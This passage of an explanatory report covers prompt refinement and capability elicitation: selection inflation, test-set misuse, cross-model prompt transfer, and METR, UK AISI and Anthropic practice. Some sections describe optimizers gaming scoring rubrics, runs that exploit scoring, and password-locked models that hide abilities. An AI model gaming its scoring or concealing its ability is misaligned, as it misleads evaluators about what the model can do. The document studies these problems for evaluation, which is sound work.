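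| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (default prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |

The trained 9B model wrote the best prompts on two of the three benchmarks, although the frontier models are presumably much better at solving the problems. This works like the weaker-refiner check and suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on the refiner being better at the task. An example prompt from training supports this, since it contains instructions not to guess and to write out every step, but no facts about any problem.

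The comparison isn't quite even, because the trained refiner had trained on each benchmark. It wrote 12,800 prompts in training, each scored on ten questions, while Opus and Sol saw only ten marked attempts. On JustLogic, a logic benchmark that none of the refiners had trained on, prompts from the three trained refiners scored between 53.0% and 54.4%. Sol's prompts scored 59.6%, and the untrained 9B model's scored 50.0%. So training taught the refiner something general, but part of its lead on the other benchmarks probably came from what it learned about those tasks.

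Much of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The target ran at its low reasoning setting. Singhal and colleagues think prompts mostly work by guiding reasoning, so they chose benchmarks on which the target does much better at higher settings. If they are right, the prompts bring out an ability that a developer could also reach by raising the setting.

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3-4B refiner raised average scores on seven benchmarks by 7.2 points for Qwen3-0.6B and by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-70B. Size is a poor guide to ability here, since Qwen3-1.7B scored ten points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmarks. The 4B refiner may therefore be about as good at these problems as the 70B target. The result for the smallest target is easier to interpret. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 39.0% with rewritten questions, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.5% with the original ones. The 4B refiner presumably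 scores higher still, so it can't have passed most of its answers on to the 0.6B model.

### Do refined prompts work on other models?

A refiner may have found useful information about the task, wording that suits one model's habits, or both. Running the finished prompt on another model helps to separate them. Task information, such as the rule that lost heating is an emergency, should help any capable model that doesn't already have it, while the wording may help only the original model or closely related ones.

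*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports this pattern on 128,000 labelled items. Instructions about meaning transferred reliably between model families, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting needed changes. In the housing example, the definition of an emergency could stay the same, but a developer might need to adjust the line telling the model to return only a label.

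Whole prompts combine both kinds of text, and they often transfer badly. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt written for one model often does substantially worse on a second model than a prompt optimised for the second. Their method learns to convert one model's prompts into another's and then applies the conversion to new tasks, which they report consistently improves accuracy. If the same conversion works on many tasks, some of the difference between the prompts must come from the models rather than the tasks.

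*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested eleven models on judging whether one text follows from another. The researchers used GEPA to tune a prompt for each model, then ran each prompt on the other ten. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with each model's default prompt, and most of the changes were neutral or negative. A prompt tuned for one model could also help a second model even when the second model's prompt did not help the first. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* cites an earlier study in which models agreed only weakly on which prompts were best, with a score of 0.238 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

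In other tests, prompts did carry over from one model to another. Most transfers in the chess study raised scores, and the prompts GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 mini. The best AIME prompt in *p1* was tuned for a 4-billion-parameter model and also helped a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. *S2LPP* found that models of different sizes tend to prefer the same prompts for answering questions, so a small model can help choose prompts for a larger one.

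Model family seems to matter for trained refiners too. Singhal and colleagues trained a refiner on puzzles with gpt-oss-20b, then had it read the attempts of five other target models and write new prompts for them. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 12.3 points on average, but its effect on the four models outside the gpt-oss family ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.4.

A prompt can transfer poorly without having been fitted to one model's habits, because a rule that helps one model will do nothing for another that already follows it. A clear drop in the score is therefore better evidence of such fitting than no change. A prompt's success on several models is no evidence against leakage, because a per-input prompt that contains the answer will work on any model that can copy the answer.

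## How can a refined prompt overstate what a model can do?

Even when the target model refines its own prompt and no answers leak, the reported score can be too high. The most common cause is probably selection inflation. A search keeps whichever prompt scored best, and the best score usually includes some good luck.

### Deriving selection inflation

Suppose that the housing office tries 20 prompts on the same 50 validation emails, and that all 20 are equally good. Each would label 60% of all emails correctly, so it makes no difference which one the office picks. The measured scores will still vary, because 50 emails are a small sample. The standard error, or typical size of the error in one score, is

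$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

or 6.9 points. Some prompts will score 53% and others 67%, and the office keeps the highest.

The errors roughly follow a normal distribution. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 averages about 1.87, so the winning score should be too high by about

$$1.87 \times 6.9 \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

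The office would expect to see about 73% for a prompt that is right 60% of the time.

This assumes that the errors are independent, but all the prompts face the same emails. If those 50 happen to be easy, every score goes up together. Shared luck doesn't help one prompt beat another, and it averages out to zero, so only the luck specific to each prompt inflates the winner. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is

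$$\kappa_k \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\theta$ is the true accuracy, $n$ the number of items and $\kappa_k$ the average of the largest of $k$ draws. With a correlation of 0.7, the last factor is about 0.55 and the inflation falls from 13 points to 7. The table gives the inflation in points for other searches with the same accuracy and correlation.

| Prompts tried | 50 items | 200 items | 800 items |
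|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

To remove the bias, the office can score the winner once on 500 fresh emails. The prompt's luck on the first 50 doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 60% again. The standard error is now 2.2 points, so the new score will usually land between 56% and 64%.

Real candidates differ in quality, and a search does find some of the better ones. If the prompts' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points and the errors were independent, the winner would score about 16 points above the average prompt on the 50 emails. About 5.5 of those points would come from higher true accuracy and 10.5 from luck.

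Inflation can occur even with a single candidate. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the office measures the change with a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will look like an improvement about one time in six, and the average measured gain in those cases will be 2.6 points. An office that keeps only apparent improvements would then record a gain for a prompt that lowers accuracy.

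### Inflation in real searches

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to overestimate the item's value. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in prompt optimizers by also scoring the results on 600 held-out items. In one experiment, they ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B as the target model and a larger Qwen model as the refiner. The table gives the average gains, in points, with 16 validation items.

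| Task | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. The gap was smaller partly because the search was shorter, since scoring each prompt on 256 items uses up the budget quickly. But even in longer runs on TREC, the overstatement was 26.5 points with 16 items and disappeared with 256. The gains in the GEPA paper come from separate test sets, so these results give no reason to doubt them.

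GEPA's prompts were not clearly worse when it used a small validation set. In the longer runs on TREC, the held-out gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set made each test less reliable but let GEPA try about ten times as many candidates. MIPROv2 tried a similar pool of instructions with either set size, and on TREC it gained only 5.8 points with 16 items, compared with 11.4 with 256.

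Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, offer a way to check whether luck alone could explain a validation gain. They subtract the seed prompt's score from the new prompt's score on each item, then shift the differences so that they average zero. A program randomly flips the signs of these differences to simulate as many candidates as the real search tried, and keeps the highest average. Repeating this 20,000 times gives the range of gains that a search could report if none of its prompts were better than the seed prompt.

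They applied this simulation to SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a page of instructions placed before the task, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target model. On competition mathematics, SkillOpt made 20 evaluations on 50 items and reported a gain of 6.0 points. Luck alone produced a median gain of 6.2 points in the simulation, and SkillOpt's gain on test items was 0.4 points. GEPA also reported a gain of 6.0 points on the same benchmark, but it had scored only three candidates on 100 items. In that setting, luck alone would produce a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and exact-match accuracy on the test items rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

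The simulation is only a rough guide because it treats candidates as independent, while each rewrite in a real search builds on earlier ones. Even a large validation gain doesn't guarantee a higher test score. With Qwen3.8-27B as the target, SkillOpt raised the validation score on HotpotQA from 62.0 to 77.6, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

Hu and Tang corrected the reported gain more effectively by scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused items than by accepting only statistically significant improvements during the search. The extra scoring took 128 evaluations, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points could still hide a modest gain, so a developer who cares about a few points needs several hundred items. They tried the significance test with 16 validation items and small Qwen models, and on TREC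 the final prompts were 7 to 12 points worse than when the search accepted any apparent improvement. A strict test on so few items rejects most real improvements along with those due to chance.

### Misusing the test set

Fresh test items only help if the refiner sees neither the items nor the prompts' scores on them. A refiner that reads the items can write their answers into the prompt, and one that sees only the scores can still favour prompts that scored well by luck. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, this bias comes from choosing the prompt, so it arises even though the target model isn't being trained.

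Tuning on test items can also happen by accident. While reproducing StablePrompt's results, Chen had to fix an overlap between the training and test items for one group of tasks. A developer can compare the text of the two sets before the search and remove duplicates. If the search has already used the whole test set, the only real correction is to collect new test items.

A subtler mistake is to score several finished prompts on the test set and report the best. StablePrompt's standard procedure takes the five prompts with the highest training rewards and reports the best of their test scores. Chen used it too, for comparability, and notes that the scores are optimistic. Suppose the five prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, and the test has 200 items. The best score will be about 4 points too high on average if the prompts' errors are independent, and about 2 points too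 high if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Chen's comparison of methods is still fair because every score has the same advantage. To avoid the bias, a developer can choose one prompt by its validation score before running the test, or report the average of all five.

Leaderboards have the same problem when many models compete on one test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models on each. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Claims of a new best model often rest on differences of this size. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The estimate comes from a single snapshot of the leaderboard, so it may not fit every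 earlier record.

#### What the score is supposed to predict

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the best score observed in one search from the average performance a team would get on fresh items if it reran the whole search and used whatever prompt the search returned. A team that plans to tune prompts regularly may want the second figure, because only that one predicts how well its next search will do.

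The SIREN method starts with the shortlist of prompts left when the search ends. It repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, uses one part to weight the prompts, and scores the weighted combination on the other. Averaging over many splits makes better use of the items than a single split. In the paper's experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, reporting the winning prompt's score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

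SIREN's figure is close to the average for its shortlist of prompts, because the weights used in the main experiments give a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another only about 11% more weight. A team that deploys only its best prompt could reasonably expect to do somewhat better.

### Gains from a weak seed prompt

A refined prompt's test score can be accurate while its gain is misleading, because the gain also depends on the seed prompt. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) give an example in *PrefPO*, which describes an optimizer of the same name. One model compares the outputs of two prompts, and a refiner then revises the prompt with the worse outputs. They tested it on nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o, an older model, as the target.

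| Prompt | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.3 |
| Ready-made prompt with three worked examples | 82.9 |
| Refined by TextGrad | 85.0 |
| Refined by GEPA | 87.0 |
| Refined by PrefPO | 87.5 |

PrefPO gained 16 points over the plain question but less than 5 over a prompt that anyone could have copied from the dataset. Both figures are correct, but the larger gain mostly shows that GPT-4o does better with examples and written reasoning.

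Hu and Tang found a larger difference between reported and held-out gains when they started GEPA from a strong prompt that an earlier run had produced. With 16 validation items, the reported gain was another 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A strong seed prompt therefore leaves less room for a real gain but doesn't prevent selection inflation.

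Researchers may have good reasons to choose a weak seed. In a pilot study, Giummarra and colleagues started from a hand-tuned prompt, and neither optimizer found anything better. They then switched to one-line seeds so the optimizers would have something to improve. To keep the comparison fair, they also tested a prompt a person had written with ordinary care. Reports of a gain should include such a baseline, along with the seed's full text and both final scores. Readers could then notice a seed like Han and Kim's, which required JSON-only output and so discouraged written reasoning.

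### Prompts fitted to the scoring rule

A lenient metric accepts answers that the user would reject. Suppose the housing office's scoring program marks an answer as correct if the right label appears anywhere in the output. A refined prompt that tells the model to list every label would score 100% and be useless to the repair team. Testing the prompt on new emails wouldn't reveal the problem, because listing every label would score 100% on those too. The office would need a stricter scoring program, or a person to read a sample of the outputs.

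Most cases are less blatant. Singhal and colleagues call it "prompt hacking" when a prompt sets tighter limits than the task requires, to make a passing score more likely. They looked for it in IFEval-Hard, their set of 148 writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. In one case, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences to a request for exactly 65. In others, it banned words that the original request allowed.

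A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. But it also flagged 13% of the original requests, which no optimizer had touched, including one that asked for an answer in English. The researchers did not check these judgements against human ratings, and they suggest relying on the relative rates more than the absolute ones. TextGrad's prompts were also nearly 15 times as long as the originals, compared with about 5 times for PrefPO's, so TextGrad's had more room for extra rules.

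Some of this "hacking" seems harmless. A writer with a limit of 300 words might also aim for 280, and the text would still satisfy the request. The extra rules do damage when they make the writing worse in ways the program doesn't measure, or when a developer reuses the prompt for a task that needs the freedom they rule out. When the researchers told PrefPO's refiner to make only minimal changes, the judge model flagged fewer of its prompts (31%), but the share of requests that passed in all 20 runs also fell, from 82% to 76%.

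#### The rubric on gpt-6

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, GEPA improved gpt-6's scores on financial analysis partly by inferring how the scoring program awarded points. The program graded several aspects of each answer separately, and the refiner received those grades when an answer failed. The refiner then wrote a section of style rules with a fixed format for the summary, the names of the figures to list, and a warning that violations would mean failure. Yang and Li recognised these rules as parts of their own rubric.

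To measure that section's effect, they removed it and tested the prompt again. The table gives the scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Test score |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 70.4 |
| Refined prompt, score in the main comparison | 89.1 |
| Refined prompt, score in the removal test | 84.4 |
| Refined prompt without the style rules | 80.9 |

Yang and Li report a 14-point gain and attribute about 3.5 points of it to the rubric and 10.5 to better instructions. But the two scores in their main comparison, 89.1 and 70.4, are nearly 19 points apart. The 14-point figure fits only the refined prompt's lower score, 84.4, which they used in the removal test. They don't explain why the same prompt got two scores 4.7 points apart. That difference exceeds both the 0.7 points they allow for repeated runs on the same day and the 2.8 points they report between days.

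It is also larger than the 3.5 points they attribute to the rubric, so the exact split isn't reliable. Oddly, the format score was perfect with and without the style rules, and the drop came entirely from the accuracy score, which fell from 68.7 to 61.7. The rubric may count the summary's wording as part of accuracy, or the drop may be noise. All the scores come from 20 test items and a single search.

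It seems fairly safe to conclude that the refined prompt contained parts of the rubric, since the paper quotes them, and that even without those parts it scored about ten points above the seed prompt.

Learning the rubric isn't always gaming it, either. If the company's analysts want summaries in that format, the refiner has discovered an unstated requirement and improved the outputs. But if the format only makes automatic scoring easier, the summaries score higher without being more useful to the analysts. Asking a few analysts to compare summaries made with and without the style rules would help show which is the case.

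### A tuned model against an untuned rival

A developer can also make a model look better by tuning its prompt and leaving competing models on their defaults. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can search or compare them. The leaderboard in the study lets developers supply their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults noticeably changed its rank.

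In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best of several prompting methods for each of six models raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. With the baseline prompt, the top two models, o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also 6% apart on average, so tuning the prompt for only the second model might have closed that gap.

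The usual correction is to give every model the same search budget and the same number of validation items, or to leave all of them untuned. Equal budgets can still favour some models. Sadjoli and colleagues, for example, used one model to criticise the prompts for all their target models, and its advice may have suited some better than others. Publishing the untuned scores next to the tuned ones would at least show how much of a model's lead depends on the tuning.

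### Once, reliably, or for ordinary users?

Even an accurate score can support a claim that is too broad. "The model can do this" might mean that it succeeded once, that it succeeds nearly every time, or that it succeeds for people who write their own prompts. If each run succeeds with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, the chances of at least one success in $k$ runs and of success in all $k$ are

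$$1-(1-\theta)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta^k$$

The table gives both chances for 20 runs.

| Success rate per run | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | almost 0% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 12% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 82% |

One success can show that a model has an ability, but it is almost no evidence that the model is reliable. A model that fails nine times out of ten will usually succeed at least once in 20 attempts.

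Singhal and colleagues report that with PrefPO's prompts, GPT-4o satisfied the rules in IFEval-Hard in 91.5% of runs on average, but it passed all 20 runs for only 82.4% of the requests. The second figure is more relevant to someone who needs every response to follow the rules.

The strict figure may itself be too high. The researchers tried up to 15 rewrites of each request and kept the first to pass 20 runs out of 20, or otherwise the one with the highest pass rate. Their description suggests that the reported scores come from those same runs. If so, selection inflation applies to the runs even though the prompt for each request is meant for that request alone. A prompt that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. If 15 such prompts each got 20 runs, the chance that at least one would pass them all is

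$$1-(1-0.9^{20})^{15} \approx 0.86$$

A second set of 20 runs for the winning prompt would correct this.

The same experiment is much weaker evidence of what ordinary users would get. GPT-4o satisfied 39.9% of the requests in their original wording, less than half the rate with the refined prompts. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because IFEval-Hard contains only requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once. On the full benchmark of 541 requests, its success rate was 81.3%. But producing the refined prompts required GPT-5 to compare outputs and rewrite each request over as many as 15 rounds, which few people would do for a task as simple as a short blog post.

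To find out how well a model works for ordinary users, researchers need prompts those users wrote, like the ones Jahani and colleagues collected for their image experiment. How well it works also depends on the product. The housing office's program puts the refined prompt above every email, so its staff benefit from it without knowing anything about prompts. If a tenant pastes the same email into a chatbot and asks whether it is urgent, the chatbot doesn't have the office's definitions, so the office's 71% can't be used to predict how good its answer will be.

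## How do evaluators search for a model's best performance and report it?

A search for a model's best score can stop too early and miss an ability, or it can fit the test too closely and produce a score the model won't match elsewhere. How hard an evaluator should work to avoid each error depends on what people will do with the result.

### What each error costs

In a safety evaluation, missing a dangerous ability is usually a worse mistake than overstating one. OpenAI (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the model's system card (a developer's public report on a model's abilities and safety tests). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. This restriction would have needlessly kept a useful tool from security teams if the tests had overstated Astra's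 ability, but attackers might also have got the ability if the tests had missed it.

Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of releasing it without precautions if it does, and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of precautions it didn't need. The precautions are worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

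If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should take precautions whenever $p$ is above 1%. A few failed prompts aren't enough to be 99% sure that an ability is absent.

In a product comparison, scores that are too high and scores that are too low do more similar amounts of harm. Inflated scores are probably the more common problem, because the seller often chooses the prompt. The buyer then pays for performance the product doesn't deliver.

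A forecast of model capabilities depends on how elicitation effort changes over time. Suppose the length of task that models can complete truly grows fourfold in a year, doubling every six months. If better elicitation of the later models multiplies their measured task length by another 1.5, evaluators will measure sixfold growth and a doubling time of about 4.6 months. Effort varies in real studies. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the set-up for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did lighter work on the rest.

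### How METR searches

METR wrote its 2024 elicitation guidelines with dangerous autonomous abilities in mind. The guidelines target the performance someone could plausibly reach with moderate further work, because a thief might fine-tune a stolen model and millions of users might try different prompts on a public one.

The evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning and their best scaffold, or harness, which is the program that gives a model tools and passes back the results of its actions. They run the model on a development set of tasks and sort its failures into the spurious and real failures described earlier and a third category that METR calls "tradeoffs". These are failures with an easy fix that might cause trouble on other tasks, such as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluators can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures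 and the five most important causes of failure overall, even if new kinds are still appearing.

Evaluators then run a separate test set. If a spurious failure occurs there, METR allows them to fix it and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. This makes sense in a safety evaluation because a bug that cuts off the instructions is no protection against anyone who can fix it, though the same practice would look like cheating in a product comparison. Similarly, METR does not allow researchers to lower the total score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat.

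METR's current routine, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is simpler. Staff choose a scaffold using a small development set, fix spurious failures, and then run each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. Language models help flag runs that may have exploited the scoring, and people review those runs. METR doesn't mention using a model to refine the prompts. The process takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent dealing with broken infrastructure and tasks.

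### Margins for what the search missed

In its evaluation protocol, METR (2024) recommends that developers raise the measured score to allow for future elicitation before they compare it with a danger threshold. The protocol's example score shows what this involves. Evaluators sort tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the level below. They add up the average success rates to get a total $L$, and convert it to hours:

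$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero above, has $L = 3.34$ and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If the evaluators think a few more months of work could add half a level, they should double the horizon to 3.4 hours, since $4^{0.5} = 2$, and compare that with the threshold.

The half level is an invented number, and choosing a real one is the difficult part. METR measured how much its own improvements to agents helped, but warns that the test tasks may have suited the agents of the time unusually well, which would exaggerate the gain. It also thinks people with access to the weights could probably do significantly better than it did. The first problem would make the estimate too high and the second would make it too low, and METR doesn't know by how much.

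Evaluators need a separate margin for random error. If a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, METR says the developer can either collect more runs, with a correction for having looked at the data early, or treat the model as above the threshold. In a later post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A developer with an eight-hour threshold would have to treat Opus 4.5 as possibly over it. The interval also doesn't account for scaffolds or prompts that METR never tried, so the allowance for further elicitation has to be added to it.

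METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their margin is sufficient. The declaration covers only approaches that people already know are likely to work, and METR accepts that another team might try a hundred strategies and find a large gain within a week. Others can check the declaration by having a second team try to beat the score or by comparing the projection with what the model later achieves. For a check that needs no waiting, METR suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure recovers the hidden ability.

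### Practice at UK AISI and Anthropic

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the institute's checklist for its own researchers. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaked data and try every prompt technique that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, mainly to save colleagues from repeating them. That record would also show how many approaches the team tried, which a reader needs to know to judge the best result. The summary gives no fixed search budget or numerical margin, and its list of techniques doesn't include having one model refine another's prompt.

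UK AISI also relates elicitation effort to the people who might misuse a model. An amateur with a chatbot can try some prompts, while a well-funded group can build a system of several agents and pay to run it. The same model could be below a danger threshold for the amateur and above it for the group, so a single "best" score doesn't describe both cases.

Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models, which it trains without the usual refusals, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The released version refused, so only the helpful-only version's result is evidence about ability. That version tried the task and performed well below the necessary level.

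Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to draw out more of a model's ability in such a test. Developers can prompt a helpful-only model, which is convenient because they can use the same model for many tests, or they can fine-tune a model for the dangerous task being tested. Fine-tuning takes more work for each ability, but it can change any part of the system, including a soft prompt. The results with password-locked models suggest that developers should try fine-tuning at least when prompting fails and missing the ability would be serious.

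Anthropic has used a model to check its elicitation. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests and looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. A grader like this can find runs in which the model didn't try, but it would be less useful for finding runs in which the model tried hard with a bad prompt.

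For ordinary benchmarks, developers often report the best of several configurations. Anthropic did so for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. When an improved check flagged three more unintended solutions, Anthropic corrected its highest single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%, rechecking only that configuration. A model can score best below its maximum effort level, so an evaluator who assumes that more reasoning is always better could miss its best result. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at "high" effort rather than "max".

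### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs relative to a human baseline. On September 3, 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of results for Astra on games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs.

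| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% (\$49,791) | 96.7% (\$23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% (\$38,166) | 98.0% (\$21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% (\$48,090) | 98.4% (\$19,285) |
| High | 54.8% (\$40,705) | 99.9% (\$18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% (\$37,317) | 98.4% (\$18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% (\$26,098) | 98.6% (\$17,332) |

The harnesses differ in how much information the model keeps as it works. With the Standard harness, Astra chooses what to write in its visible notes and carries those forward. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI designed these features and uses them in its own products.

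OpenAI had complained about the generic harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also found a large effect.

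The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 35.9 points. Even with no reasoning effort, the adapter beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points, so the missing memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of thinking. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each score, so there are no confidence intervals. Noise might explain why low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness, but it can't plausibly explain six large differences in the same direction. The policy also caps spending at \$10,000 a run, and all twelve listed costs are above that.

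ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models, because models from every company get the same minimal interface. It uses the adapter score to measure how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. The leaderboard will show both scores, with labels.

The adapter changes what reaches the model at every later step, whereas a refined prompt only changes its instructions. No refiner was involved either, so the difference isn't an elicitation gap for prompts. It still supports a similar conclusion about ability, because Astra's weights were the same and ARC Prize describes nothing in the adapter that contains information about particular games. Astra could solve nearly all the games once it could use its own earlier reasoning.

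Like a prompt, a harness can contain such information. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had evidently put their own understanding of the first game into the harness. This is why ARC Prize keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard.

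Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both, Astra still leads by 54.9 points, a very large improvement. The other 37.2 points of the reported lead came from giving only Astra a better memory.

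### Equal effort or best effort?

Equal effort means giving every model the same prompt, harness and budget. Score differences then can't come from one team working harder, and another laboratory can repeat the test on a known budget. But identical conditions may suit some models better than others. For example, a harness that discards reasoning handicaps a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning.

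Evaluators can instead look for the best set-up for each model. Customers will often use a model with its provider's own tools, and attackers will use whatever works, so this can be closer to real use. But nobody can confirm that every model got an equally good search, and the company with the largest budget may tune for longer. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with Strands' own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the claim holds up on comparable games, giving both models their best set-up would erase Astra's lead over Opus 5. The figure is Strands' own, though, and a harness built for one benchmark may not help elsewhere.

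How much the choice of scaffold matters varies a lot. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. It found no significant difference, and METR's earlier tests had also suggested that the specialised scaffolds were probably no better. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of resamples of the data, while Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result. Developers built these tools for work with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though there was no user.

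Starace found larger effects with three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need web searches and files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results went against this. Structured scaffolds, with separate planning, helped the two stronger Anthropic models most clearly on the harder questions.

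The 28-point difference excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Starace's results suggest that a shared scaffold can favour one model over another, much as a shared prompt did in the chess benchmark.

For a safety evaluation, it seems right to try as hard to elicit a model's best performance as the relevant attackers could. Buyers should compare models as they will use them, with equal budgets for any tuning. For a forecast, evaluators should keep the procedure constant, or at least rerun an older model whenever they improve the procedure, so they can measure how much of the apparent progress came from that improvement.

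### What to put in the report

A single percentage doesn't show which of these things an evaluator did. The example below, again with invented figures, shows how the housing office could report its refined prompt.

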